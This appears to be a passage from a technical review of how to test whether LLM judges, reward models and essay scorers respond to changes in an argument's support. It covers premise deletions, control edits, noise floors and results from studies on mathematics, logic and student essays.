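Of 300 planted claims, 275 passed all five gates, and the main results use only those. One claim that failed three gates was that seventeen of the cryptocurrency Ethereum's 19 upgrades had moved prices, where the original passage had "two". The 92% pass rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the 300 had already been selected from rewrites proposed by three models. A language model also applied the gates, with help from automatic searches for leaked wording. For moral arguments, where the effect on support is a matter of judgement, human checkers seem safer.

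### From scores to measures

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out contribution of a premise. If q is the grader's score, then for premise *i*

cᵢ = q(all) − q(all but *i*).

Stahl and colleagues used this formula to decide which sentences to delete from learners' essays. A positive cᵢ means deleting the premise lowered the score. The formula also works for the filler sentence, and for a paraphrase one can likewise subtract the new score from the old.

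Suppose the grader produces these average scores on a 10-point scale:

| Version | Score | Drop from original | Drop expected from a good grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8 | | |
| P2 deleted | 7.5 | 0.3 | Clearly above zero |
| Filler deleted | 7.4 | 0.4 | About zero |
| Paraphrase | 7.7 | 0.1 | About zero |

Deleting the remark about egg cartons lowered the score more than deleting the linked premise did. A tester who had only the first two rows would miss this and report a success, because the score fell when the linked premise was deleted. Selectivity is the drop after the support-changing edit minus the drop after the control edit. Here it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the grader fails. It may be giving higher scores to longer texts, or it may lower the score of any text that has lost a sentence.

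With the paraphrase as the control, selectivity would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the grader would appear to pass. The paraphrase is the wrong control here because it is about as long as the original, so it measures the effect of rewording and not the effect of losing nine words, which the filler deletion measures. A tester should report selectivity against each control separately, since averaging the results could hide the failure.

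The original's score cancels out, so selectivity against the filler is the score without the filler minus the score without P2, or 7.4 − 7.5. The test therefore compares two texts of the same length, one without its moral principle and the other without a remark about packaging.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) made this kind of comparison for two programs that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. Removing evidence moved one program's score by 0.125 standard deviations on average, ignoring direction. But across 93 papers, removing evidence lowered each program's score by only about 0.03 standard deviations more than removing neutral text did, and both margins of error included zero. An audit found some removals were invalid, but leaving out the five affected pairs made little difference.

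With many arguments, the tester can also report a directional pass rate, the share of edits that moved the score in the predicted direction by more than some tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, a grader whose scores vary at random will pass about half the time, so 55% is a poor result. The tester should also compute this rate for the control deletions, where a high rate is a bad sign.

Some graders return a verdict such as "sufficient" or "insufficient", or choose between two arguments. The equivalent measure for them is the flip rate, the share of edited pairs in which the verdict or preference reverses. Chen and colleagues report it for seven LLM judges. A judge that reverses its verdict more readily will catch more of the edits that should change it but also react to more control edits, so they first set each judge's threshold to keep its verdict on at least 90% of the controls. On average,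 the judges then reversed their verdicts after 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them and 5.5% of the control edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed more than two in five of the edits that should have changed its verdict. The study used scientific claims, and stronger models exist, but the results show that a judge can keep its verdict under nearly all irrelevant edits and still miss most of the relevant ones.

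Chen and colleagues argue that no single number should replace the two rates. They point out that a simple average of the two success rates gives 50% to both a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit, though both are useless. Selectivity is better because it gives both judges zero. But it can't distinguish a judge with flip rates of 32% and 5% from one with 67% and 40%, which would be far more erratic in use.

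The control rate also shows when a grader has merely become more reactive. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an LLM judge looked for errors in answers, sometimes with a source document. The judge caught 61% of the errors with no document and 76% with a document that belonged to a different question, but its false alarms also rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The irrelevant document made the judge flag more of everything, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance.

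### How much does a score move by itself?

These measures mean little until the tester knows the noise floor, which is how much the score varies when identical text is scored several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers fifty times each. A model's scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, so any single score was uncertain by about ±1.2. A drop of 0.3 between two single scores would be well within that range.

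Averaging helps, but slowly. If single scores have a standard deviation *s* and the tester scores each of two versions *n* times, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about

1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*).

With *s* = 0.6, ten scorings of each version give a margin of ±0.53, and thirty give ±0.30. If the averages in the egg example came from ten scorings each, the selectivity of −0.1 would be compatible with a true value of about +0.4, so the tester couldn't conclude either that the grader tracks support or that it doesn't. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take nearly 280 scorings of each version. Scoring a hundred different arguments three times each takes about as many and is usually better, since it also shows whether the result depends on this particular argument.

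These figures are only a guide. Yagubyan's answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, where scores have little room to rise, so the noise could be larger in the middle of the scale. Noise can also vary between items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), an LLM judge scored 312 table transcriptions three times each. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the transcriptions, but a few sets of scores were far apart.

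Verdicts are noisy too. In Yagubyan's experiment, 13.6% of the judges' choices between two answers differed from the same judge's majority choice. On the two questions about ethics, one model's choices never varied, while the other's differed from its majority choice 27% of the time, though two questions are too few to say much about moral material. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to match the fifty-vote verdict with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word, reduced the inconsistency to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

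A tester who compares only average scores can miss changes in individual outcomes between identical runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts at a temperature of zero. Rerunning the comparison with no changes altered 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss), but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out.

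Yorke's correction for noise is easy to apply to edited arguments. It takes the share of outcomes that differ between two setups and subtracts the average share that differ when each setup is rerun. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes under the old instructions and 19.3% under the new ones, so only 6.7 percentage points could be attributed to the change in instructions. If deleting P2 reverses 27% of a grader's preferences, most of those reversals could also be noise.

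Close comparisons are the least stable. Yorke's reruns changed 43.4% of outcomes where the judge had found no difference between the answers, but around 5% where it had a strong preference. A flip rate therefore depends partly on how evenly matched the arguments were. It also depends on the prompt, since rerun disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across Yorke's eight sets of instructions for the same model. The tester needs a separate noise floor for each grader and prompt.

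A shift in scores can be real even when it is smaller than the judge's usual variation. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, points out that some shifts this small go in the same direction across many items. A tester should look at both how far scores drop and how consistently they drop across items.

Human graders also have a noise floor. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives an example from a large collection of arguments scored by crowd workers. Two arguments oppose capital punishment on almost the same grounds, that it is against God's will and that only God decides who lives and who dies. One scored 0.42 and the other 1.0. The second states its conclusion more explicitly, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. People also remember what they have just read, so they can't score the same text afresh ten times. It is better to give each version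 to a different, large group of people.

Repeated scoring, like averaging over more raters, reduces only the noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that LLM judges scored student essays consistently, but that each judge's scores were wrong in a particular direction. It concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Scoring the egg argument a thousand times would give a more precise average, but that average would still reflect the grader's bias toward longer texts.

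A standard reliability statistic cannot always replace rescoring. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated KR-20, a common measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another. The value was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no scoring errors, so the statistic described the answers and revealed almost nothing about the judge.

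A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to predict which of a panel's verdicts were wrong without using the correct answers. They combined three warning signs: the panel has no clear preference, individual judges' confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses predict, or the judges' probabilities shift when the answers swap places or the instructions change slightly. On a set of chat comparisons, the majority verdict was wrong 34% of the time overall, but only about 20% in the half with the lowest predicted risk. In one comparison every judge chose the same wrong answer, but they were among the most sensitive in the dataset to the order of the answers. If a verdict on the egg argument changes this easily under control edits, a change after deleting P2 is weak evidence that the judge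 noticed the missing principle.

### When a good grader fails

Even with the noise under control, a grader that tracks support perfectly can fail the test. One reason is that it may supply the deleted premise itself, as in the credence example. To find premises that few readers would supply, the tester can show people the shortened argument and ask what is missing. If most of them write something like P2, then P2 is a poor premise to delete. Telling the grader to rely only on what the argument states may also help.

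Another premise may repeat the deleted one. Suppose the egg argument also included the premise that nobody should cause great pain for a trivial gain. Deleting either statement of the principle would then barely lower the score, so both would have a cᵢ near zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in dividing credit among a team of language models. If every model has an identical clone, removing any one model makes no difference, so the leave-one-out method assigns no credit to any of them.

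A common alternative is the Shapley value, which, as *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) explains, averages an element's contribution across subsets of the others. Suppose the argument scores 8 with one or both statements of the principle and 4 with neither. Whichever statement comes first adds 4 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 2. This is fairer than the zero each would get from single deletion, but two linked premises also get 2 each if the argument scores 8 with both and 4 otherwise. Deleting the premises singly and then together distinguishes the two cases, because a single deletion leaves the score unchanged if the premises repeat each other and lowers it by 4 points if they are linked. This method also requires scoring fewer versions of the argument. Exact Shapley values for four premises need scores for 16 versions, and some of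 those, such as one containing only P3, would hardly read as arguments.

The scale may also keep the score from changing when the support changes. An argument that scores 1 out of 10 can't score lower, and one that far exceeds the standard for a 10 may still deserve a 10 after losing a premise. Whole-number scores can hide a small loss, because a grader can notice it and still return the same number. The tester should choose original arguments that score near the middle and allow decimals or a 100-point scale.

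Asking the grader to compare the original directly with the edited version avoids the limits of the scale, but it is a different task, because a missing premise is much easier to spot when the two texts are side by side. Yagubyan also found that judges often picked a winner between answers they scored almost identically. A grader that does well in direct comparisons might therefore still overlook a missing premise when it scores one argument at a time.

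Finally, the grader's instructions may cover more than support. A grader told to score overall quality might reasonably raise the score when a controversial premise is deleted. Selvam and Ghosh had a similar mismatch because they asked judges to flag any factual error, but their labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted one. When a human reviewer checked 25 apparent false alarms, 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. Instructions for a test of support should define support, have the grader assume that the stated premises are true, and exclude style and persuasiveness from the score.

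### When a bad grader passes

The opposite mistake is to attribute a drop in score to lost support when something else caused it. Deleting a sentence can make the text incoherent. If P2 were followed by "This principle applies to eggs too", deleting P2 would leave "this principle" referring to nothing, and a grader that scores only coherence would lower the score. The tester should repair such references, and discard the edit if human checkers still find the result less natural than the control.

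The matched filler deletion controls for length, but testers shouldn't assume that length affects scores just because the two are correlated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) looked at texts on which two versions of a judge gave unusually different scores, and found that length was among the best predictors of the gap. A model then shortened 24 of the texts to about 69% of their length while keeping every technical claim, and both judges scored the short and the unchanged versions three times. Shortening the texts hardly changed the gap, and the results ruled out an effect larger than about 0.2 standard deviations.

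Verbal cues are harder to remove. P2 is the only premise that contains the word "wrong", which also ends the conclusion. A grader that only rewards shared vocabulary would lower the score when the tester deletes P2. To check for this, the tester can swap P2 for "Causing severe delays for a minor benefit is wrong", which keeps the length, the grammar and nearly all the words but isn't about hens. If the score falls as far after this swap as after the deletion, shared vocabulary can't explain the drop.

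When a machine writes the edits, a grader may also recognise the rewritten sentences by their style. To deal with this in tests of factual accuracy, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (*Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*) compare their corrupted answers with a machine paraphrase of the correct answer instead of the human original. They make four versions of the paraphrase, each with more errors than the last, so a good grader's scores should fall at each step. The same design would work for an argument that loses one premise after another.

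Chen and colleagues' method can find cues that nobody thought of. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in a pair from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and hedging words. On four public collections for checking graders, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The designers of one collection, RewardBench, had limited the length of the better answers to try to stop graders from scoring well just by preferring long ones. As a result, always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A tester can train a similar program on pairs in which one text has lost a premise and the other has lost a filler sentence. If the program can tell them apart much more than half the time, a grader could do the same without following the argument.

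## What happens when premises are deleted, weakened or swapped?

Human checks on edits matter because deleting a sentence from an ordinary argument often leaves the conclusion just as well supported. Stahl and colleagues found this when they used the leave-one-out formula cᵢ to choose which sentences to delete from essays by English learners.

### Deleting sentences from learners' essays

The researchers started with 8,965 argumentative essays by writers from 25 language backgrounds. To avoid arguments that already had gaps, they kept only essays that their scoring programs rated above 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and only paragraphs of at least four sentences. In one paragraph, the writer explains why many governments ban smoking in restaurants. Deleting the sentence "Smoking is not healthy to anyone" leaves only one reason, that society now sees smoking as wrong.

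Stahl and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the sentence to delete. One rule picked an argumentative sentence at random. Another picked the sentence with the highest cᵢ, using scores from an automatic essay scorer. A rule based on centrality picked the sentence that had most in common with the rest of the essay, and the full method combined cᵢ with centrality. Five native or bilingual English speakers then judged whether the deletions had made 200 arguments less sufficient, equally sufficient or more sufficient:

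| Rule for choosing the sentence | Less sufficient | Equal | More sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Highest cᵢ | 47.5% | 39.0% | 13.5% |
| Centrality | 53.5% | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Full method | 61.0% | 29.0% | 10.0% |

A tester who deleted sentences at random and assumed that support always fell would therefore be wrong about nearly half of these arguments. Some deleted sentences may have repeated other sentences, and readers may have supplied some of the missing ones themselves.

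In the full corpus that the method produced, about 37% of the deleted sentences were claims rather than premises. The annotators could still mark those arguments down, because they had to consider whether the conclusion was clear as well as whether the premises supported it.

Oddly, annotators judged the argument more sufficient after one deletion in ten. Some of the deleted sentences may have been distractions, but noise probably explains many of these cases. The annotators' agreement was only 0.25 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people order everything the same way and about 0 when their orderings are unrelated. They also never saw a version that had lost only a filler sentence, so nobody knows how often they would have called such a version less sufficient too.

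Low agreement about sufficiency is common. Liu and colleagues describe another set of student arguments, on which annotators' overall agreement was 0.77 (Krippendorff's α). Agreement was 0.14 among the arguments that at least one annotator called insufficient, about a third of the set. Leaving out the arguments that everyone accepted is bound to lower the figure, but people evidently often disagree about which arguments have a gap.

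The row for cᵢ is the most interesting for testing graders. If the essay scorer tracked support, the sentence whose deletion lowered the score most should usually have provided more support than a random sentence. But deleting it reduced sufficiency slightly less often than deleting a random sentence, which suggests that the scores depended mainly on something else.

With 200 arguments, the margin of error on the difference between two rows is roughly ±10 percentage points, so the six-point gap could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the scorer did no better than random deletion than to conclude that it did worse. The full method's lead over random deletion is also within that margin, but its lead over cᵢ alone is larger.

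The comparison with random deletion has two further problems. The other rules deleted only sentences whose removal left a natural-looking transition, but the random rule skipped this filter. The rows for random deletion and centrality are also identical in all three columns. This could be a coincidence, but if someone copied a row by mistake, the true figures for random deletion could be different.

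The scorer also measured more than support. Stahl and colleagues trained it to predict an essay's organization and thesis clarity as well as the strength of its argument, using features such as word sequences, length and language errors. It scored whole essays, while the annotators judged single paragraphs. A sentence that announces the essay's thesis could therefore affect the essay's score a lot but add little support within its own paragraph. The result is more a warning against using a general quality score to measure support than evidence that the scorer predicts essay quality poorly.

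Awkward text left by the deletions probably doesn't explain the findings. Three of the researchers rated 50 original and 50 shortened arguments for naturalness on the three-point scale, and the averages were 2.28 and 2.22. The deletions were still partly detectable. After training on such arguments, a small language model correctly classified whether a sentence was missing at a marked position 72% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering no. That result is from 2023. Today's judges are far more capable, but most recent tests of whether they detect gaps use mathematics.

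### Deleting steps from mathematical solutions

In mathematics and formal logic, it is easier to establish which premises a conclusion needs. An example in *LogicGraph* (2026), a collection of logic puzzles, closely resembles the egg argument without P2. The solution has to derive "controlled" from the facts "operational" and "dispensers", using the rule that the two facts together imply it. One model's solution stated both facts and drew the conclusion but never cited the rule. A formal checking program rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to the judges supplying the missing rule, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

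Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, measured rates. Four open models judged worked solutions to grade-school word problems and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required calculation, and some contained an invented fact. The table gives the share that each judge marked invalid:

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
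|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. The largest judge's rejection rate was only 2.7 percentage points higher for these solutions than for the intact ones, although it caught far more of the invented facts. Qwen2.5-3B rated almost everything valid, so its results are weak evidence about either kind of edit.

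Madiraju points out that passing these solutions is defensible. Suppose a solution says that Maya bought 12 boxes of 6 pencils and gave away 10, so she has 62 left. It never states that she started with 72, but the judges had to decide whether the answer follows, and it does. A missing moral principle can be different, because P2 can't be calculated from P1 and P3. But if most readers would consider P2 a platitude, supplying it is no more careless than multiplying 12 by 6.

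Asking about completeness directly should remove this excuse. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, did so with stronger judges: GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025. They took 450 solutions to competition problems in which human labelers had marked every step as correct and useful, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each. The judges scored how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4:

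| Grader | 10% deleted | 70% deleted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 2.91 | 0.84 |
| Reference | 3.47 | 2.17 | 1.30 |

Deleting steps lowered the scores, but a solution missing most of its middle still got about 3 out of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave full marks to about 95% of the solutions with 10% of the middle deleted, so its scores could hardly have reflected the loss of one or two more steps.

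The reference scores also come from GPT-4.1 rather than people, but for these it was given the complete solution and the deleted steps. The same model took off 1.30 points with this information and 0.87 without it. This is consistent with the concern that a grader might spot a gap when comparing two versions of an argument but overlook it when scoring one alone.

Even the smaller drops may overstate how well the judges detected missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted only steps that the labelers had found useful. Without a control deletion, they could not rule out that scores fell partly because the text was shorter.

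Judges also overrate flawed proofs that nobody has edited. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that 48 experts and seven LLM judges gave to more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by language models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 higher than the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The experts' rubric let proofs omit steps that a specialist would find trivial, so the judges' higher scores aren't simply due to experts being stricter about obvious steps. But the proofs contained errors of every kind, so these figures can't show how much of the overrating involved missing steps.

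### Missing premises and contradictory ones

Graders often respond very differently to deleting a premise and swapping it for a false or unrelated one, even though the swap seems like a more severe version of the deletion.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. The problem statement serves as the premises, since it contains the facts the solution must use to derive its answer. The researchers removed the statement, replaced it with one from another problem, or randomly changed its numbers. For one of the reward models, they measured how much each edit shifted the scores. Removing the statement shifted them least, replacing it shifted them more, and changing its numbers generally shifted them most, especially on grade-school word problems. They measured absolute changes, so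 the results don't show whether scores rose or fell.

The direction is clearer from a practical test called best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the reward model's scores are useful, the selected solutions should be correct more often than the language model's answers without selection. The table gives average accuracy across four collections of problems:

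| Reward model | No selection | Original problem | No problem | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B scoring outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B scoring steps, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the first row, where removing the problem lowers the gain by only 0.4 points. But that reward model adds only 2.1 points even with the problem, so a large drop wasn't possible. The Llama model that scores outcomes adds 10.4 points, and removing the problem lowers that by 3.0, so the problem does affect its choices. Still, most of that gain remains when the problem is removed, but none remains when it is replaced with the wrong one.

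A grader can respond to contradictions without checking whether anything supports the conclusion. If the problem mentions 12 boxes and the solution multiplies by 15, the grader can find the mismatch by comparing the two numbers. If the problem is deleted, the solution has nothing to contradict, so the grader has to work out what the solution needs and notice that it is missing.

The same thing could happen with the egg argument. Suppose a tester replaces P1 with "Caged hens live comfortable lives". This clashes with the appeal to severe suffering in P2, so a grader that checks only for clashes would lower the score. The same grader might not lower the score if the tester deleted P1, even though deletion also removes the fact P2 applies to. A large drop after the swap therefore can't replace a deletion test.

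A more charitable explanation of these results is that a reward model can probably reconstruct much of a word problem from its solution, which usually repeats the important numbers. If so, the deletion fails the requirement that no other sentence restates what the tester removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than real reasoning quality, but their experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the premises from one that recovers them from the solution.

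The judges in *C2-Faith* also seemed at first to do better with contradictions than with gaps. Mittal and Arike had a language model rewrite one step in each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add" to "subtract". When shown the earlier steps and asked whether the next one followed, the judges caught between 83% and 95% of the altered steps. They also rejected between 10% and 30% of the original steps, so the two rates differed by 65 to 82 percentage points.

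In that task, however, the judges were told where to look. When they had to search the whole solution for an error, they reported one in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but also in 40% to 55% of the untouched ones, a difference of only 34 to 54 points.

Altered steps may be even harder to catch in a moral argument, because it contains few symbols to check. The altered steps that o4-mini missed had a lower density of mathematical symbols than those it caught (0.139 versus 0.235). Only a few altered steps fooled all three judges, and most of these were in ordinary language and still sounded plausible.

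In a further experiment, Madiraju gave the small Gemma-4-E2B model a partly worked solution in which an intermediate number had been either deleted or replaced with a wrong one. When the number came from the middle of the solution, the model still reached the correct answer 77.5% of the time after a deletion, but only 22.5% of the time after a replacement. Across all positions, it flagged only about a third of the wrong numbers. The model seems to have recalculated missing numbers but used the numbers it was given.

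Models are also more likely to accept an unsupported premise if it supplies missing information. One of Madiraju's word problems asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. If the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answers that the total cannot be determined. If it adds instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplies and answers $42. Across four models, the rate of "cannot be determined" answers was 8 to 30 percentage points lower with usable premises than with useless ones, although neither kind had any basis in the original problem.

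Madiraju accepts that this can be reasonable, since people normally go along with what a questioner stipulates. A grader should do the same in a test of support. If a tester replaces P2 with "Causing any suffering to any animal is always wrong", most readers will find the new principle less acceptable, but it supports the conclusion just as strongly. A grader that assumes the stated premises are true should give about the same score, and a drop would mean that it was scoring the premise's plausibility.

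### Putting a premise back

Results from Casa, the method of imagining a premise absent and then introducing it, offer some evidence that support is easier to measure as a change. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested Casa on 57 sound and 143 fallacious everyday arguments, using two small language models from 2023. With Llama 2, it classified 79.0% of the arguments correctly, compared with 70.0% when they asked the same model directly. With Tulu, it classified 77.0% correctly, compared with 59.5%.

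These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because labelling every argument fallacious would be right 71.5% of the time. On a second set, from articles about climate change, Casa with Llama 2 reached 67.9%, below the 71.7% that the same strategy would get. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it weights sound and fallacious arguments equally. Labelling everything fallacious scores about 42 on either set. Casa with Llama 2 scored 73.4 on the everyday arguments and 61.2 on the climate arguments, while asking the model directly scored 66.8 and 48.0.

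When Liu and colleagues left out the comparison with an imagined situation without the premise, and estimated only how likely the conclusion was given the premise, macro-F1 on the everyday arguments fell from 73.4 to 65.8. Such a drop would be expected if the comparison helped the classifier. The evidence is indirect, though, because fallacious and sound arguments in these collections differ in topic and wording as well as in support, and a classifier could use those differences.

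Later in the study, Casa produced objections to student arguments that it had classified as insufficient, and GPT-4 revised the arguments to answer them. When Casa used Llama 2, people judged the revised version more sufficient in 58% of cases and the original in 7%. When the objections came from asking Llama 2 directly, the figures were 51% and 26%. A tester could use such revisions to check whether a grader gives the improved argument a higher score, but would first need to control for length and GPT-4's more fluent style.

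### Updates that strengthen or weaken a claim

Some datasets include, for each claim or inference, one new sentence that should strengthen it and another that should weaken it. Adding a sentence usually leaves the original wording alone, unlike changing "severely" to "occasionally", but it still tests whether a score moves the right way when the reasons change.

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, collected 11,245 such pairs about causes and effects. In one, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The high cost of rebuilding strengthens the connection, while generous help from neighboring countries weakens it. They used the pairs to test three automatic measures of causal strength, which should rise after a strengthening sentence and fall after a weakening one:

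| Measure | Rose after a strengthening sentence | Fell after a weakening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| CEQ | 83.1% | 17.5% |
| ROCK | 32.5% | 68.6% |
| CESAR | 84.6% | 75.8% |

CEQ, a measure based on which words tend to occur together, rose after most of the strengthening sentences, but also after 82.5% of the weakening ones, so it seems to have gone up whenever someone added relevant-looking text. ROCK usually fell, whichever kind of sentence was added. Only CESAR, Cui and colleagues' own measure, distinguished the two kinds. None of these measures is a modern LLM judge, but the experiment shows why a test needs both edits that should raise the score and edits that should lower it. CEQ would have looked accurate if it had been tested only on strengthening sentences, and a grader that lowers its score after any change will pass every deletion test.

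The best-known dataset of this kind is δ-NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues released in 2020. Crowd workers wrote the updates, and others rated their effect on a five-point scale. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example based on an image caption. A reader might infer from "A group of people sitting around a rectangular table" that the people have a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes this much less likely. Other items concern everyday events or social norms.

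GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identifies the direction correctly for 92.6% of the caption items. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that this is higher than the human accuracy in the original paper. Current models presumably do at least as well, so telling whether a single fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion about an everyday situation is no longer very hard for them.

The same models could still fail a perturbation test, because the input in δ-NLI shows that something has changed and the model only has to predict the direction. The original annotators also gave no probabilities, so the data can't be used to determine how far a score should move.

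There is some evidence that models apply new information too narrowly. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a 2026 experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues in which people and three frontier models saw a rule, an instance of it and a counterexample. The models gave up the rule about as often as people did, but they almost never revised related beliefs. If a tester weakens a principle in one sentence, a grader with this tendency might react to that change but still give full credit to a later sentence that depends on the principle.

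The social norms in δ-NLI are the closest of these materials to moral arguments. They come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday judgments about how people should behave. An invented example in the same style is the norm that it is rude to leave a party early. Learning that the host is about to give a speech strengthens the norm, and learning that the guest's child is ill weakens it. A tester could ask a grader to score the case for the norm with each update and check that the score is higher with the speech than with the illness.

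The 92.6% figure doesn't cover these items. High accuracy on image captions may not carry over to them, because people can disagree on moral grounds about how an update affects a norm. The norm items also have no premise apart from the update, so they can show whether a grader responds to a single reason for or against a moral claim, but not whether it detects that a linked argument like the one about eggs has lost its principle.

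## What happens when the conclusion is hidden or reversed?

Reversing an argument's conclusion removes its support even if every premise stays the same. If a tester keeps P1 to P4 of the egg argument but changes the conclusion to "Buying eggs from caged hens is not wrong", the premises count against the new conclusion. Support is a relation between premises and a conclusion, so it changes when the conclusion is reversed. A grader whose score doesn't depend on the content of the conclusion must be measuring something else, such as how good the premises look.

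A tester can check whether a score depends on the conclusion by hiding the conclusion or reversing it. Hiding it is the weaker test, because readers can often supply a missing conclusion, as they can a missing premise, and a grader that did so could reasonably give the same score. A grader shown the opposite conclusion doesn't have that reason to give the same score.

### Hiding the conclusions of student arguments

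Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, hid the conclusions of 1,029 arguments from 402 student essays. Annotators had already labelled 681 of the arguments sufficient and 348 insufficient. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict these labels from different parts of the text:

| Text given to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
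|---|---|
| Full argument | .876 |
| Argument with its conclusion masked | .875 |
| Conclusion only | .553 |
| Full argument with its conclusion marked | .885 |
| Argument with a machine-written conclusion instead | .878 |

Answering "sufficient" every time would score about .40, and human annotators scored .883 on a subset of the arguments. The classifier therefore came close to human performance without seeing the arguments' conclusions. Masking the conclusion lowered the score by .001, much less than the typical variation of about .03 between training runs. Marking where the conclusion was helped slightly, so the conclusion was of some use.

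Gurcke and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned what the premises of sufficient arguments usually look like. Students who write good premises also tend to write conclusions that follow from them, so the label can be predicted from the premises alone. The insufficient arguments quoted in the paper all rest on a single case, such as one anti-smoking campaign in Turkey, and a classifier can detect that without the conclusion. Gurcke and colleagues conclude that the available data "barely enables a study of sufficiency assessment" as the theory defines it.

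The study also shows why the conclusion should matter. The researchers had the language model BART write new conclusions from the premises. In one insufficient argument, a student describes playing the guitar to feel better when studying goes badly, and concludes that we should all develop a personal hobby. BART concluded instead that playing an instrument is very important to the writer. The student's experience supports that conclusion well, but it gives little support to a claim about everyone. The correct label therefore depends on the conclusion, but a classifier given only the premises has to label both versions the same way.

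The researchers judged that BART had written a sufficiently supported conclusion for 29 of 50 insufficient arguments. But five outside annotators rated BART's conclusions slightly lower for sufficiency than the originals. Across 100 arguments, half of them labelled sufficient, BART's conclusions averaged 2.87 on a five-point scale and the originals averaged 2.92.

Gurcke and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the text, so their masking result shows that premises are enough to predict the labels, but not that the classifier trained on full arguments ignored the conclusions. The annotators, too, may have weighed each conclusion carefully and still produced labels that the premises predict. A more informative test would train a classifier on full arguments and then show it the guitar premises with each conclusion in turn. Xu and colleagues came closer to this kind of test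 when they removed the problem statement without retraining the reward models, which kept most of their gains.

### Negating the claim

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) reversed the conclusions in the test from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item in the test has a claim, a reason and two candidates for the unstated premise that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The candidates are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first makes the reason support the claim, while the second makes it support the opposite claim.

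BERT, a language model from 2018, chose correctly 77% of the time in the best of 20 training runs. People without training on the task averaged 80%, so BERT's result looked like a breakthrough. But BERT still reached 71% when Niven and Kao trained and tested it on the candidates alone, without the claim or the reason. Many of the answers could be guessed from the candidates' wording. In 64% of items, for example, only one candidate contained the word "not", and that candidate was correct in 61% of those items.

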